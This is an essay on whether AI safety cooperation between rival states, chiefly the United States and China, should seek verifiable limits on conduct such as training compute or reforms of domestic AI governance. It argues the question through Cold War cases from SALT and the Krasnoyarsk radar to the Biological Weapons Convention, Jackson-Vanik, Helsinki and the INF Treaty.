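# Whether AI safety cooperation with rival states should target verifiable behaviour or internal governance

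## The two options and the ideas behind them

AI safety cooperation between rival states consists of agreements, exchanges and parallel steps meant to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, including accidents, misuse by terrorists, and an arms race that could end in war. The most important rivalry here is between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. A government that wants such cooperation can ask its rival to limit conduct that outsiders can check, or to change how it regulates and oversees AI at home.

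Washington could ask Beijing to limit the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Compute is the processing work that goes into a training run, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Or Washington could ask Beijing to create an independent regulator with access to the laboratories that build the models. The compute limit is crude because it would catch a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. A good regulator would notice the difference, but it would report to Beijing, and Washington would learn only what Beijing chose to pass on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI hardware, similarly distinguishes domestic regulators from bodies that verify treaties. A domestic regulator has legal authority over companies inside its borders and limited reach beyond them, so it needs quite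 different tools.

### Three levels of internal governance

Internal governance means how a state runs its own affairs, and requests to change it vary widely in how demanding they are. The least demanding requests concern laboratories' safety practices, such as which tests they run before release or who may halt a training run. More demanding requests concern AI laws and the regulators that enforce them. The most demanding requests concern the political system itself, meaning who holds power and who can take it away.

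People who would not ask a rival to change its political system are often willing to work with it on laboratory practice and law. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible AI agreements into five families. In one, states regulate AI development and deployment by shared rules, and in another they share knowledge, including technologies that make AI safer. None of the five requires a state to change its form of government. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), examines which safety research rivals could share without handing over secrets or dangerous capabilities, and finds research on verification and on shared protocols well suited. It explains cooperation between rivals by their mutual interests, such as managing a risk that neither side can manage alone.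 For example, in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union without waiting for a change of government there. Neither paper argues that political systems should be left out of cooperation, so their omission is evidence of a common habit more than of a considered refusal.

The levels can also be hard to separate. Making a regulator independent of the companies it inspects is an ordinary legal reform, but making it independent of the ruling party in a one-party state changes the political system. A negotiator who asks for an "independent" regulator without saying what it should be independent of may ask for the second while meaning the first.

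### Conduct that nobody can check, and governance that anyone can

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment. The evidence may come from a state's own satellites, sensors and spies, which diplomats call national technical means, or from on-site inspections by the other side or an international body. Harack and colleagues distinguish commitments that are verifiable in theory from those that are verifiable in practice. A commitment is verifiable in theory if keeping or breaking it leaves evidence that the other side could discover. The location of a physical object is verifiable in this sense, unlike a declaration of intent. A commitment is verifiable in practice if someone can obtain the evidence on terms both sides accept.

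It is easy to assume that conduct is the checkable option and governance the uncheckable one. Examples exist for all four combinations.

| | Another state can establish it | Another state cannot establish it today |
|---|---|---|
| **Conduct** | Building battleships beyond the limits of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty | Keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, as the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 |
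| **Internal governance** | Passing an AI law and bringing cases under it | Running no secret programme that breaks that law |

The bottom row follows a point that Harack and colleagues make about proof. A state can fairly easily show its legal code, and even its enforcement actions, but it would struggle to show that it was doing nothing in secret to undercut them, because that would require looking everywhere such activity might be hidden. The nuclear pledge is awkward to place for the same reason, since neither president can open every command system to the other.

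A commitment that cannot be verified now may become verifiable as technology improves. Harack and colleagues judge that rules for computation in data centres, which would include a limit on training size, are not verifiable today but could become so after about five years of serious work. The "verifiable" request in the opening example therefore depends on methods that still have to be developed. States sometimes sign agreements that they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought that covert breaches were unlikely to threaten their security seriously, a view that few people in either capital would take of AI.

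### Engagement, containment and Kennan's expectation

The choice of request reflects a broader choice between engagement and containment. Engagement is a policy of trade, contact and agreements with a rival, while containment is a policy of limiting its power and reach. Either policy may or may not aim to change the rival's political system. A government may engage only to improve the rival's conduct, or because it expects trade and contact to loosen the political system from within. It may contain a rival only to stop it from expanding, or because it believes years of frustration will weaken the system.

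Kennan (1947), an American diplomat writing in *Foreign Affairs*, held both aims of containment. He traced Soviet secretiveness and duplicity to the internal nature of Soviet power and expected them to last until that nature changed. He warned that whenever Moscow softened its tone for tactical reasons, some Americans would announce that "the Russians have changed". Although his diagnosis concerned the Soviet political system, his immediate advice was about conduct. He argued that the Kremlin had no timetable and could therefore retreat before superior force without panic, so the United States should meet it with steady counter-force wherever it pushed. American demands should leave Moscow a way to comply without too much damage to its prestige.

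Kennan expected the strain of containment to change the Soviet Union from within. He described an exhausted population, lopsided industry and a party that had transferred supreme power only once, in a struggle that took twelve years and millions of lives. Over ten or fifteen years of successful containment, he argued, American policy could force more moderation on the Kremlin and encourage tendencies that must end in "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". He thought the seeds of decay were probably there but conceded that nobody could prove it. Many readers took the article as a call for military containment, although he had meant political measures such as the Marshall Plan, which sent American aid to post-war Europe. Kennan later accepted the blame, admitting that his writing "was at best ambiguous".

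The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, forty-four years after the article, but a single case cannot show that outside pressure was the cause. For AI, the delay matters as much as the outcome. A government that puts off safety cooperation until a rival's regime changes is exposed to whatever that regime's laboratories build in the meantime.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Limiting what a rival builds without changing its government raises the problem of seeing inside its facilities. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms when they could in principle negotiate the outcome an arms race would give them and save the money. Fear of secret cheating, the obvious reason, explains little by itself because a state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect its facilities.

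Their model has a state B that might arm and a state A that watches it. In each period B can spend an amount $k$ on arming, which succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability $\tau$. A rewards B for compliance and withdraws the reward when it learns of a breach. There is a reward large enough to keep B honest if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,(W-V).$$

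$S$ is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most A can offer. $W$ is what B could expect once armed, $V$ is what B gets when A punishes it, and $\delta$, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward B would lose, weighted by the chance that A finds out, either because the arming succeeded or because A caught the attempt. The right side is B's net gain from cheating.

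Better detection raises the left side, so there is a minimum level of $\tau$ that makes a deal hold, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It rises with the prize for successful cheating, $W-V$. For example, take the invented values $\delta=0.95$, $\lambda=0.1$, $k=0.1$ and $S=2$. A must catch about one failed attempt in six if the prize is 6, and about one in two if it is 12.

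If A's own intelligence services can learn enough to reassure it, the two states can make a "closed deal" with no inspectors. If the services can't, B has to open itself to monitoring. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Past some level of openness, A would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The most openness that B can safely accept is called the security requirement. An open deal is possible only if the minimum openness that reassures A is no higher than this maximum.

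In the model, if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, A would see a breach at once and respond just as it would have done without a treaty, and until then both sides would save the cost of arming. The obstacle to a deal, on this account, is that inspection would also reveal other secrets.

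The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the argument well. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them, so the great powers could limit them without inspections. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none, because conscripts could swell an army quickly and civil aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. Only inspectors could have policed such limits, and Britain, though an open society, refused them. Its ministers feared that France would see how thin British stocks were, what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and would stop trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack. The United States, another open society, had similar worries about letting Japan learn the state of its defences in the Philippines.

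Closed states usually have more to lose from inspection. Coe and Vaynman contrast a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites, where much is already public, with a state whose government controls the press and whose military runs the relevant facilities. The same inspection exposes far more in the second. Internal governance thus affects which conduct a rival can verify, even when no treaty mentions it. A more open political system would make checking easier, but closed governments have the most reason to refuse a demand for openness. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by New Books Network, adds that leadership transitions and social unrest can make arms control possible, so a rival's domestic politics may create an opportunity for agreement without outside pressure.

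Coe and Vaynman name two other things that ease the trade-off. A trusted third party could inspect and report only whether the state complied, provided neither side suspected it of bias or of harbouring spies. Better sensors can also make inspectors unnecessary, which Coe and Vaynman think may be why most arms control agreements date from the later twentieth century.

The model assumes, with too little scrutiny, that A will act on what it sees. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical in any case. If so, even perfect detection would deter very little. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous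 Mistake*, extend this scepticism to AI, arguing that Washington and Beijing are investing heavily in it because it can strengthen a state. The objection is serious, but it applies to both options, because a government that will not punish a breach it can see is unlikely to punish another state for neglecting its regulator.

### Why AI is a hard case

War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, applies Coe and Vaynman's warning to AI and pairs it with work by Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe on dual-use technology, which has both civil and military applications. Nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, so Vaynman and Volpe ask more specifically how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civil one, and how widely armed forces and the civil economy use the technology. States need closer monitoring to catch a breach when the two versions look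 alike, and that monitoring exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

Agreements can cope with either difficulty alone. Civil and military nuclear programmes look much alike in their early stages, but nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so governments could let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ships are used everywhere, but warships are easy to tell from freighters. Agreements fail when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is also widespread, a combination the two scholars call a dead zone. Of the twenty-four weapons technologies they reviewed, they place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 in this zone. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. In the late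 1970s, for example, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could in principle seize satellites as well as repair them. The United States refused, saying the shuttle was civilian, but could not find a way to prove it.

Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, because the same chips and much the same software can serve a hospital or a missile command, and the difference may lie deep inside the code. Armed forces and businesses are also adopting AI for almost everything, so an inspector who examined a model closely enough to judge its purpose could learn a good deal about both. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and finds it the worst case on every one, with dual use "inseparable" and verification "unobservable". War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear agreements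 rested partly on each side's acceptance that it could not escape the other's weapons, whereas an AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis.

"Unobservable" describes software better than the machines that run it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls compute governance a source of "quantifiable and verifiable" measures, and Harack and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects in finite supply. The more of them a state can account for, the less room remains for a hidden project. AI stays in the dead zone because nobody can tell from a chip count what a model is for, but the ability to count chips suggests that a limit on quantity has better prospects than a ban on military purposes. Vaynman and Volpe recommend that states manage actions whose effects others can observe and leave capabilities alone,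 although this means responding only after the damage. In their terms, a ceiling on training would still be a limit on capability, so advice to "target behaviour" can mean quite different treaties depending on who gives it.

### Four questions for any agreement

Anyone judging an agreement between rivals can ask what each side promised, what outsiders could see, what full checking would have revealed, and what happened. Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows the danger of confusing what outsiders see with what full checking would reveal. Iraq was under an international demand to give up its weapons of mass destruction, but its officials obstructed inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. Unrestricted checking would have found no such weapons, only programmes that Iraq had suspended by 1996 but planned to resume once sanctions ended. Senior American officials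 read the obstruction as proof of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Coe and Vaynman give a different reason for the obstruction. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Washington's formal request concerned weapons, and therefore behaviour, but in Baghdad it was also a threat to the political system, because any inspection that satisfied the Americans would have put Saddam at risk.

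## Arms limits, a weapons ban and human rights demands: bargains with the Soviet Union

Unlike Iraq in the 1990s, which was a defeated state under orders to disarm, the Soviet Union was roughly the equal of the United States in nuclear weapons, so Washington had to bargain with it. Between 1972 and 1975 the two governments reached agreements on weapons that satellites could count and on a class of weapons that nobody could check, and Washington also tried to use trade to get Moscow to treat its own citizens differently. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union throughout those years, so a change of regime explains little of the difference in how the bargains turned out.

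### Launchers and satellites

In May 1972 Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Interim Agreement, usually known as SALT I, froze both countries' numbers of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's defences against such missiles to two sites, and two years later they lowered the limit to one. A country able to shield its cities might be tempted to strike first, so each side wanted the other's cities to stay exposed.

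Under both agreements, each government would monitor the other by national technical means, mostly satellites, without inspectors. In the SALT I text, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, both promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or use "deliberate concealment measures" against it. But neither had to change how it already built and overhauled weapons, so Moscow could keep assembling submarines under its existing roofs. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, and it let the Soviet government keep almost all of its secrecy.

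The Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body, dealt with complaints from both sides in private. Moscow objected that the shelters American crews put over missile silos during upgrades blocked its satellites' view, and in 1977 Washington made the shelters smaller. In 1976 Moscow acknowledged that it was late in dismantling old launchers that it had to scrap as new submarines went to sea, and it caught up within months.

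The reliance on satellites also shaped what the two governments chose to limit. Satellites could count silos but couldn't see how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I therefore left both sides free to fit one missile with several warheads aimed at different targets. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreements for Nixon and was by then Secretary of State, defended the result to the Senate in September 1974, in a statement printed in the Department of State Bulletin. He said the Soviet Union had been adding more than 200 land-based missiles and about eight missile submarines a year, and that the freeze capped this growth without ending any American programme. He also warned that the number of warheads was growing far faster than the number of missiles, and that an arms race would be virtually inevitable without a limit on warheads. The freeze limited missiles as promised, but the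 competition moved to warheads. A ceiling on the compute used in AI training could similarly divert effort towards improvements that need no bigger training run.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty's rule on large radars later provided the clearest test of checking by satellite. Such a radar can warn of incoming missiles or guide the interceptors that shoot them down, and an observer may not be able to tell which it is for. The negotiators therefore required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward.

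In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A press report in the CIA's files, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, described it as 479 feet long and 288 feet wide, more than 450 miles from the nearest border, and pointing north-east across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration called it "almost certainly" a violation of the ABM treaty. Moscow replied that the station was for tracking objects in space, and kept saying so in public even after Vitaly Katayev, an official on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar did contradict the treaty. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, later published the note.

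Over the next three years Moscow let American visitors tour the site and offered to hand the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Washington rejected every compromise short of demolition, and in August 1988 it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar came down (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders, although Katayev's note shows that the party's staff had the facts in writing nearly three years earlier. Shevardnadze also said that the radar had made Washington wary of further agreements (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989).

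Satellite images had shown where the radar stood and which way it faced, but not its purpose. American officials feared that it would manage a nationwide missile defence. Katayev described an antenna placed to cover missiles arriving from the north-east, which suggests an early-warning radar in a forbidden place. The rule depended on location, so the radar clearly broke it whatever its purpose. Six years passed between discovery and admission, so exposure alone did not end the breach. But the Soviet Union never finished the station, so the breach harmed it diplomatically and brought no military gain. The episode also counts partly against the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that Washington is reluctant to call out violations, but the Reagan administration still signed a major missile treaty with Moscow in December 1987, while the radar was standing.

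The Soviet Union complained in turn that the United States was replacing its old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with modern ones, though neither place is on American territory. *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, an internal Soviet paper published by the National Security Archive, makes the complaint about Thule. The United States answered that it was only modernising radars that the treaty had accepted. The Soviet complaint had some substance, because the two sides had never agreed how far a government could rebuild an old radar before it became a new one. Shevardnadze repeated the complaint in the speech in which he admitted the Soviet breach.

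### A ban without inspectors

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in April 1972, a month before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Unlike the ABM rule on where radars could stand, this ban depended on the purpose of a laboratory's work, and the same steel tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where Moscow held a veto.

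Nixon had already ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet leadership enlarged its own after signing the ban. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, whose scientists turned anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. Ken Alibek, its deputy director, who moved to the United States in 1992, said it employed tens of thousands of people.

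Outsiders had one good chance to discover the cheating. An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. In 1980 Washington accused Moscow of letting spores escape from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and in 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to argue this. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime specialist in biological arms control, found their account plausible. The security police had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes that pointed to inhaled spores. Meselson could not take a team to the city until 1992. The team worked out where the victims had been on one day in early April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. Livestock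 had died further along the same line.

American officials had been right for twelve years without being able to prove it. Satellite photographs couldn't show what was growing inside the compound, and talks with Soviet doctors misled a careful scientist. The decisive evidence on the wider programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the whole enterprise. American and British leaders raised the matter with Moscow privately, partly to protect the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the other agreements they were negotiating with him. This is the kind of reluctance the National Institute has in mind.

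In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites and saw aerosol test chambers and production equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but its hosts denied any weapons work. A Soviet team toured American sites that December. Alibek, who was on it, later wrote that the tour convinced him that the United States really had given up its biological weapons programme, which he had been taught to doubt. Inspections can correct false suspicions as well as confirm true ones, and some of the people who ran the Soviet programme had justified it by the belief that the Americans were cheating too.

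Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. In 1992 he admitted the programme to President George H. W. Bush, banned it by decree and told a newspaper that the military had caused the deaths. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another, with military sites to follow. Visits took place in 1993 and 1994, including Russian visits to plants of the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on terms for the military sites, and the arrangement had lapsed by about 1996. Despite the change of political system and Yeltsin's confession, foreign inspectors have never seen inside the main Russian military laboratories, including the one at Sverdlovsk.

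The United States has also resisted inspection. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added checks to the convention. It argued that the checks would fail to catch cheats while exposing its biodefence work and its companies' secrets, an example of the trade-off between transparency and security. A few weeks later the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet as defensive research.

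### Sakharov's warning and Kissinger's reply

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had argued since the early 1970s that a closed society would behave in this way. In August 1973 a deputy prosecutor warned him to stop meeting foreigners, and he responded by inviting Western journalists to his Moscow flat. The dissidents' underground bulletin recorded what he told them, and an English edition appears as *About Sakharov, Dec ’73* in A Chronicle of Current Events (2016). He warned that détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, would be dangerous without democratisation. Such a détente, he said, would relieve the Soviet Union of economic problems it couldn't solve alone and let it build up its strength, until a disarmed world faced a powerful state that hid everything from outsiders. But in *Sakharov: Years in Exile*, he recalled that he had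 supported détente at the same press conference because it reduced the risk of war.

In his Nobel lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*, Sakharov (1975) applied the argument to arms control. He wanted every government to declare its military strength before disarmament began, and international inspection groups to check compliance. He thought both required greater openness in society. His son-in-law Efrem Yankelevich identifies three arguments behind this position: a state that threatens its own citizens will threaten its neighbours, citizens with rights can restrain military spending and foreign policy, and a government can't prepare for aggression in secret where information moves freely.

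Only the last of these is about verification, and satellites partly address it. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space is an awkward case for Sakharov, who believed that his own protests against testing had contributed to it. The Soviet Union was as closed then as in 1973, but other states could detect such explosions from far away. The treaty left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on the inspections needed to tell them from earthquakes. So a closed state could take part in arms control where its conduct left evidence outside its borders.

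Kissinger gave the fullest reply to this way of thinking in his 1974 Senate statement. He denied being neutral between freedom and tyranny, but said that the need to prevent nuclear war limited what America could do about other countries' internal affairs. The United States would insist on responsible international behaviour and treat it as "the primary index of our relationship". He also warned, as Kennan had, that if only a change in Soviet motives could justify détente, Americans would look for signs of one, mistake a softer tone for a new philosophy, and swing between euphoria and suspicion. Kissinger thought America had little economic leverage anyway, because its credits were a tiny fraction of the capital available to Moscow and a full economic boycott at the height of the Cold War had not transformed the Soviet system.

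Kissinger still expected the Soviet system to change, and argued that it would do so more readily as tension fell. Sakharov also hoped for reform, but he wanted Western governments to insist on openness from the beginning. Kissinger thought that such a demand would lose the agreements without bringing reform.

Kissinger's position has a weakness, which is that it can judge a state only by behaviour that others can see. The Soviet leadership had founded Biopreparat earlier in the year he testified. Sakharov was no better able to discover it, but his argument at least gave a reason to expect something like it.

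### Trade for exit visas

Their practical quarrel was over emigration. In August 1972 the Soviet government ordered citizens with higher education to pay a "diploma tax" before leaving, which few could afford. The tax fell mostly on Jews, who made up most of the applicants. Senator Henry Jackson proposed to deny the Soviet Union normal tariffs, known as most-favoured-nation status, and American government credits until it allowed free emigration. Representative Charles Vanik led the effort in the House. Kissinger complained that Congress had raised Soviet domestic practices only after the 1972 agreements, adding a new condition to a finished bargain. That is true of the May summit, but Jackson had outlined his plan in September, before the two governments signed their trade agreement in October.

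Korey took part in the events he describes in *Jackson-Vanik* and favoured the amendment. His best evidence concerns the months before it became law. On 15 March 1973 Jackson reintroduced it with the support of three-quarters of the Senate. On 19 and 20 March Moscow let forty-four Jews with higher education leave without paying the tax, and a Soviet journalist close to the security police wrote that the government would no longer enforce it. The Forward reported in *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration* that Brezhnev held a closed session of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on the amendment on 20 March. These dates are so close together that other explanations for the retreat are hard to sustain.

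The larger bargain failed. In 1974 Kissinger negotiated with Soviet diplomats on one side and Jackson and two other senators on the other. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, mentioned 45,000 emigrants a year, the senators suggested 75,000, and Jackson settled on a "benchmark" of 60,000. An exchange of letters in October recorded Soviet "assurances" that harassment of applicants would stop. Eight days later Gromyko wrote to Kissinger denying that his government had given any such assurances. Kissinger kept that letter from the Senate and testified in December that the assurances existed. Moscow published the letter on 18 December, when Congress was about to pass the trade bill, and cancelled the trade agreement in January 1975.

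The public breach had a financial cause besides offended sovereignty. In the same weeks Congress capped credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, when Moscow had wanted more than $1 billion over three. Korey argues that the cap broke the deal because the Soviet side lost most of its payment. If he is right, Moscow was willing to change its domestic practice in return for enough credit, and objected to the amount. Gromyko's October letter, written before the final vote on the cap, suggests that Moscow also objected to having the exchange put in writing.

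The table's figures up to 1982 are the sum of the yearly counts for Israel and the United States in Tolts (2021), *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*. The later figures follow American Jewish organisations' counts of arrivals.

| Year | Emigrants (thousands) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1 | |
| 1971 | 13 | Moscow relaxes exit rules in March |
| 1972 | 32 | Summit in May, diploma tax in August |
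| 1973 | 35 | Moscow stops collecting the tax |
| 1974 | 21 | Negotiations with the senators; Congress passes the amendment in December |
| 1975 | 13 | The amendment becomes law; Moscow cancels the trade agreement |
| 1976 | 14 | |
| 1977 | 17 | |
| 1978 | 29 | Talks on a second SALT treaty |
| 1979 | 51 | SALT II signing in June, invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | 22 | |
| 1981 | 9 | |
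| 1982 | 3 | |
| 1983 to 1986 | about 1 each year | |
| 1987 | 8 | Missile treaty signing in December |
| 1988 | 19 | |
| 1989 | 72 | |
| 1990 | 213 | First American waiver of the amendment |

Neither side's account fits these numbers. In February 1976 Kissinger said in San Francisco, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, that open linkage had "sharply reduced Soviet emigration". Linkage means making agreement on one matter conditional on concessions on another. But departures had already fallen by 40 per cent in the first half of 1974, when he was still bargaining quietly and the amendment was not yet law. The war between Israel and its neighbours in October 1973 had probably also made some families less keen to go. More people left in 1973 than in any of the next five years, so the opposite claim, that mass emigration began only after the amendment passed, is also wrong.

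Supporters of the amendment point to the record emigration of 1979. Korey attributes it to Moscow's wish for the Senate to ratify the second SALT treaty, and he notes that Hungary, a Soviet ally, gave written assurances on emigration in 1978 in return for American trade benefits. But The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, points out that Washington did not waive the amendment for the Soviet Union until 1990, so the promised exchange of trade for visas explains none of the large changes in Soviet emigration before then. The general state of relations doesn't explain them in any simple way either, because emigration rose between 1976 and 1979 while détente was falling apart.

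The threat of the amendment ended the diploma tax, a narrow but valuable result. Once it became law, the amendment gave Moscow a reason to let more people leave when it wanted something from the Senate, but it could not keep emigration high after the invasion of Afghanistan, when Moscow had little left to gain. Emigration became free when Gorbachev's government decided to allow it. Compliance was also unusually easy to check for a demand about domestic policy, because most emigrants passed through Vienna, where relief workers counted them. Harassment of people still waiting for a visa was much harder to count.

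### Helsinki

At Helsinki in August 1975, thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, signed the Final Act of a conference on European security. Moscow wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and largely got it. In return it accepted language on human rights, family reunification and the flow of information, part of it in a chapter diplomats called the "third basket". The Final Act was not a binding treaty, and its only means of enforcement was a series of meetings to review how the signatories were carrying it out.

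In his Nobel lecture that December, Sakharov welcomed the link between security and human rights but saw "absolutely no real improvement" at home in the months since, and in some cases an attempt by hardliners to tighten controls. He said that disabled people could not go abroad for artificial limbs that Soviet industry failed to supply, and that some 300,000 ethnic Germans wanted to leave for West Germany, which would take sixty years under the quota of 5,000 a year.

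The Final Act's aftermath gives grounds for both hope and pessimism. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record violations of the promises their government had signed and printed in its newspapers. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania and elsewhere, and Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Final Act in their manifesto, Charter 77. An American committee that supported these dissidents grew into Human Rights Watch. Inside the Soviet Union, the police then suppressed the movement. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, the government banished Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky in 1980, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982. Yankelevich describes the Soviet human rights movement as virtually crushed by the early 1980s, though he credits Sakharov with helping it last more than ten years.

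The agreement gave outsiders better information about Soviet repression but did not reduce it for at least a decade. Its review meetings kept the subject on the diplomatic agenda, and at the Vienna meeting of 1986 to 1989 Moscow promised to remove nearly all obstacles to emigration. It is impossible to know whether Moscow would have done so without Helsinki. The agreement could plausibly have mattered because Gorbachev's advisers knew the text and could quote it against conservatives, but this depended on a reformer being in office.

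Pressure on behalf of named people sometimes worked faster. When the Soviet press attacked Sakharov in the late summer of 1973, the American National Academy of Sciences warned its Soviet counterpart that arresting him would damage scientific exchange. According to Time's 1973 report *Soviet Union*, the campaign then stopped abruptly, and Moscow ceased jamming several Western radio stations for the first time since 1968. However, *A Chronicle of Current Events* recorded that the attacks resumed on 18 September. The scientists' threat was specific, and they could carry it out without an act of Congress.

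### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, tests both Kissinger's argument and Sakharov's. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two states had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. A complete ban is easier to police than a ceiling because even one missile breaks it. Even so, the treaty went far beyond satellite monitoring. Inspectors checked the declared bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice.

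Inspectors also lived outside one missile factory in each country, the Americans at Votkinsk in the Urals and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. The Votkinsk plant had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20. Satellite images could show a railway wagon leaving the plant, but only someone at the gate could establish what was inside.

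The United States discovered during the negotiations that there were limits to the inspection it would accept. Early in 1987 it proposed inspections almost anywhere in either country. Once the Soviet Union showed that it was ready to accept something like this, American intelligence agencies and defence companies began to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors at their own secret plants, and the administration narrowed its proposal to listed sites. For years American officials had blamed Soviet secrecy for the absence of inspection. That secrecy was a real obstacle, but it also meant that they had not had to decide how much access to give in return.

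The missile treaty supports Kissinger's side of the argument in that it dealt with weapons and contained no human rights conditions. The Soviet Union was still a one-party state with a powerful security police, and the Jackson-Vanik amendment still denied it normal trade. Sakharov's side can point out that no Soviet leader before Gorbachev had accepted inspection on anything like this scale. Gorbachev took office in 1985 and began to loosen censorship the next year. In September 1986 his government agreed at Stockholm to let foreign inspectors observe military exercises on its territory and gave up the right to refuse them. That December he let Sakharov return to Moscow. The missile treaty came a year later.

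This order of events fits the idea that a more open government can tolerate inspectors, but it does not show that openness was the cause. Sakharov had suggested another cause. In a message from the early 1980s that Yankelevich quotes, he predicted that Moscow was unlikely to give up its medium-range missiles until the West deployed its own. NATO began deploying them in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks, and four years later Moscow agreed to scrap the whole category. Western deployment would explain well why Moscow traded away its missiles, but less well why it let Americans live at Votkinsk. A third possibility is that Gorbachev wanted relief from military competition so that he could repair the economy, and that this aim led to both domestic reform and the treaty.

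Earlier Soviet conduct suggests that a closed government could accept narrow access in principle, where the site had nothing else to hide. In 1976 Brezhnev signed a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, for jobs such as excavation, that gave American observers the right to attend some of the largest, though it did not come into force until 1990. When Sakharov returned to public life, he did not insist that arms control wait for democracy. In February 1987 he urged Moscow to stop making missile cuts conditional on American concessions over missile defence, and within two weeks Gorbachev separated the medium-range missiles from that dispute.

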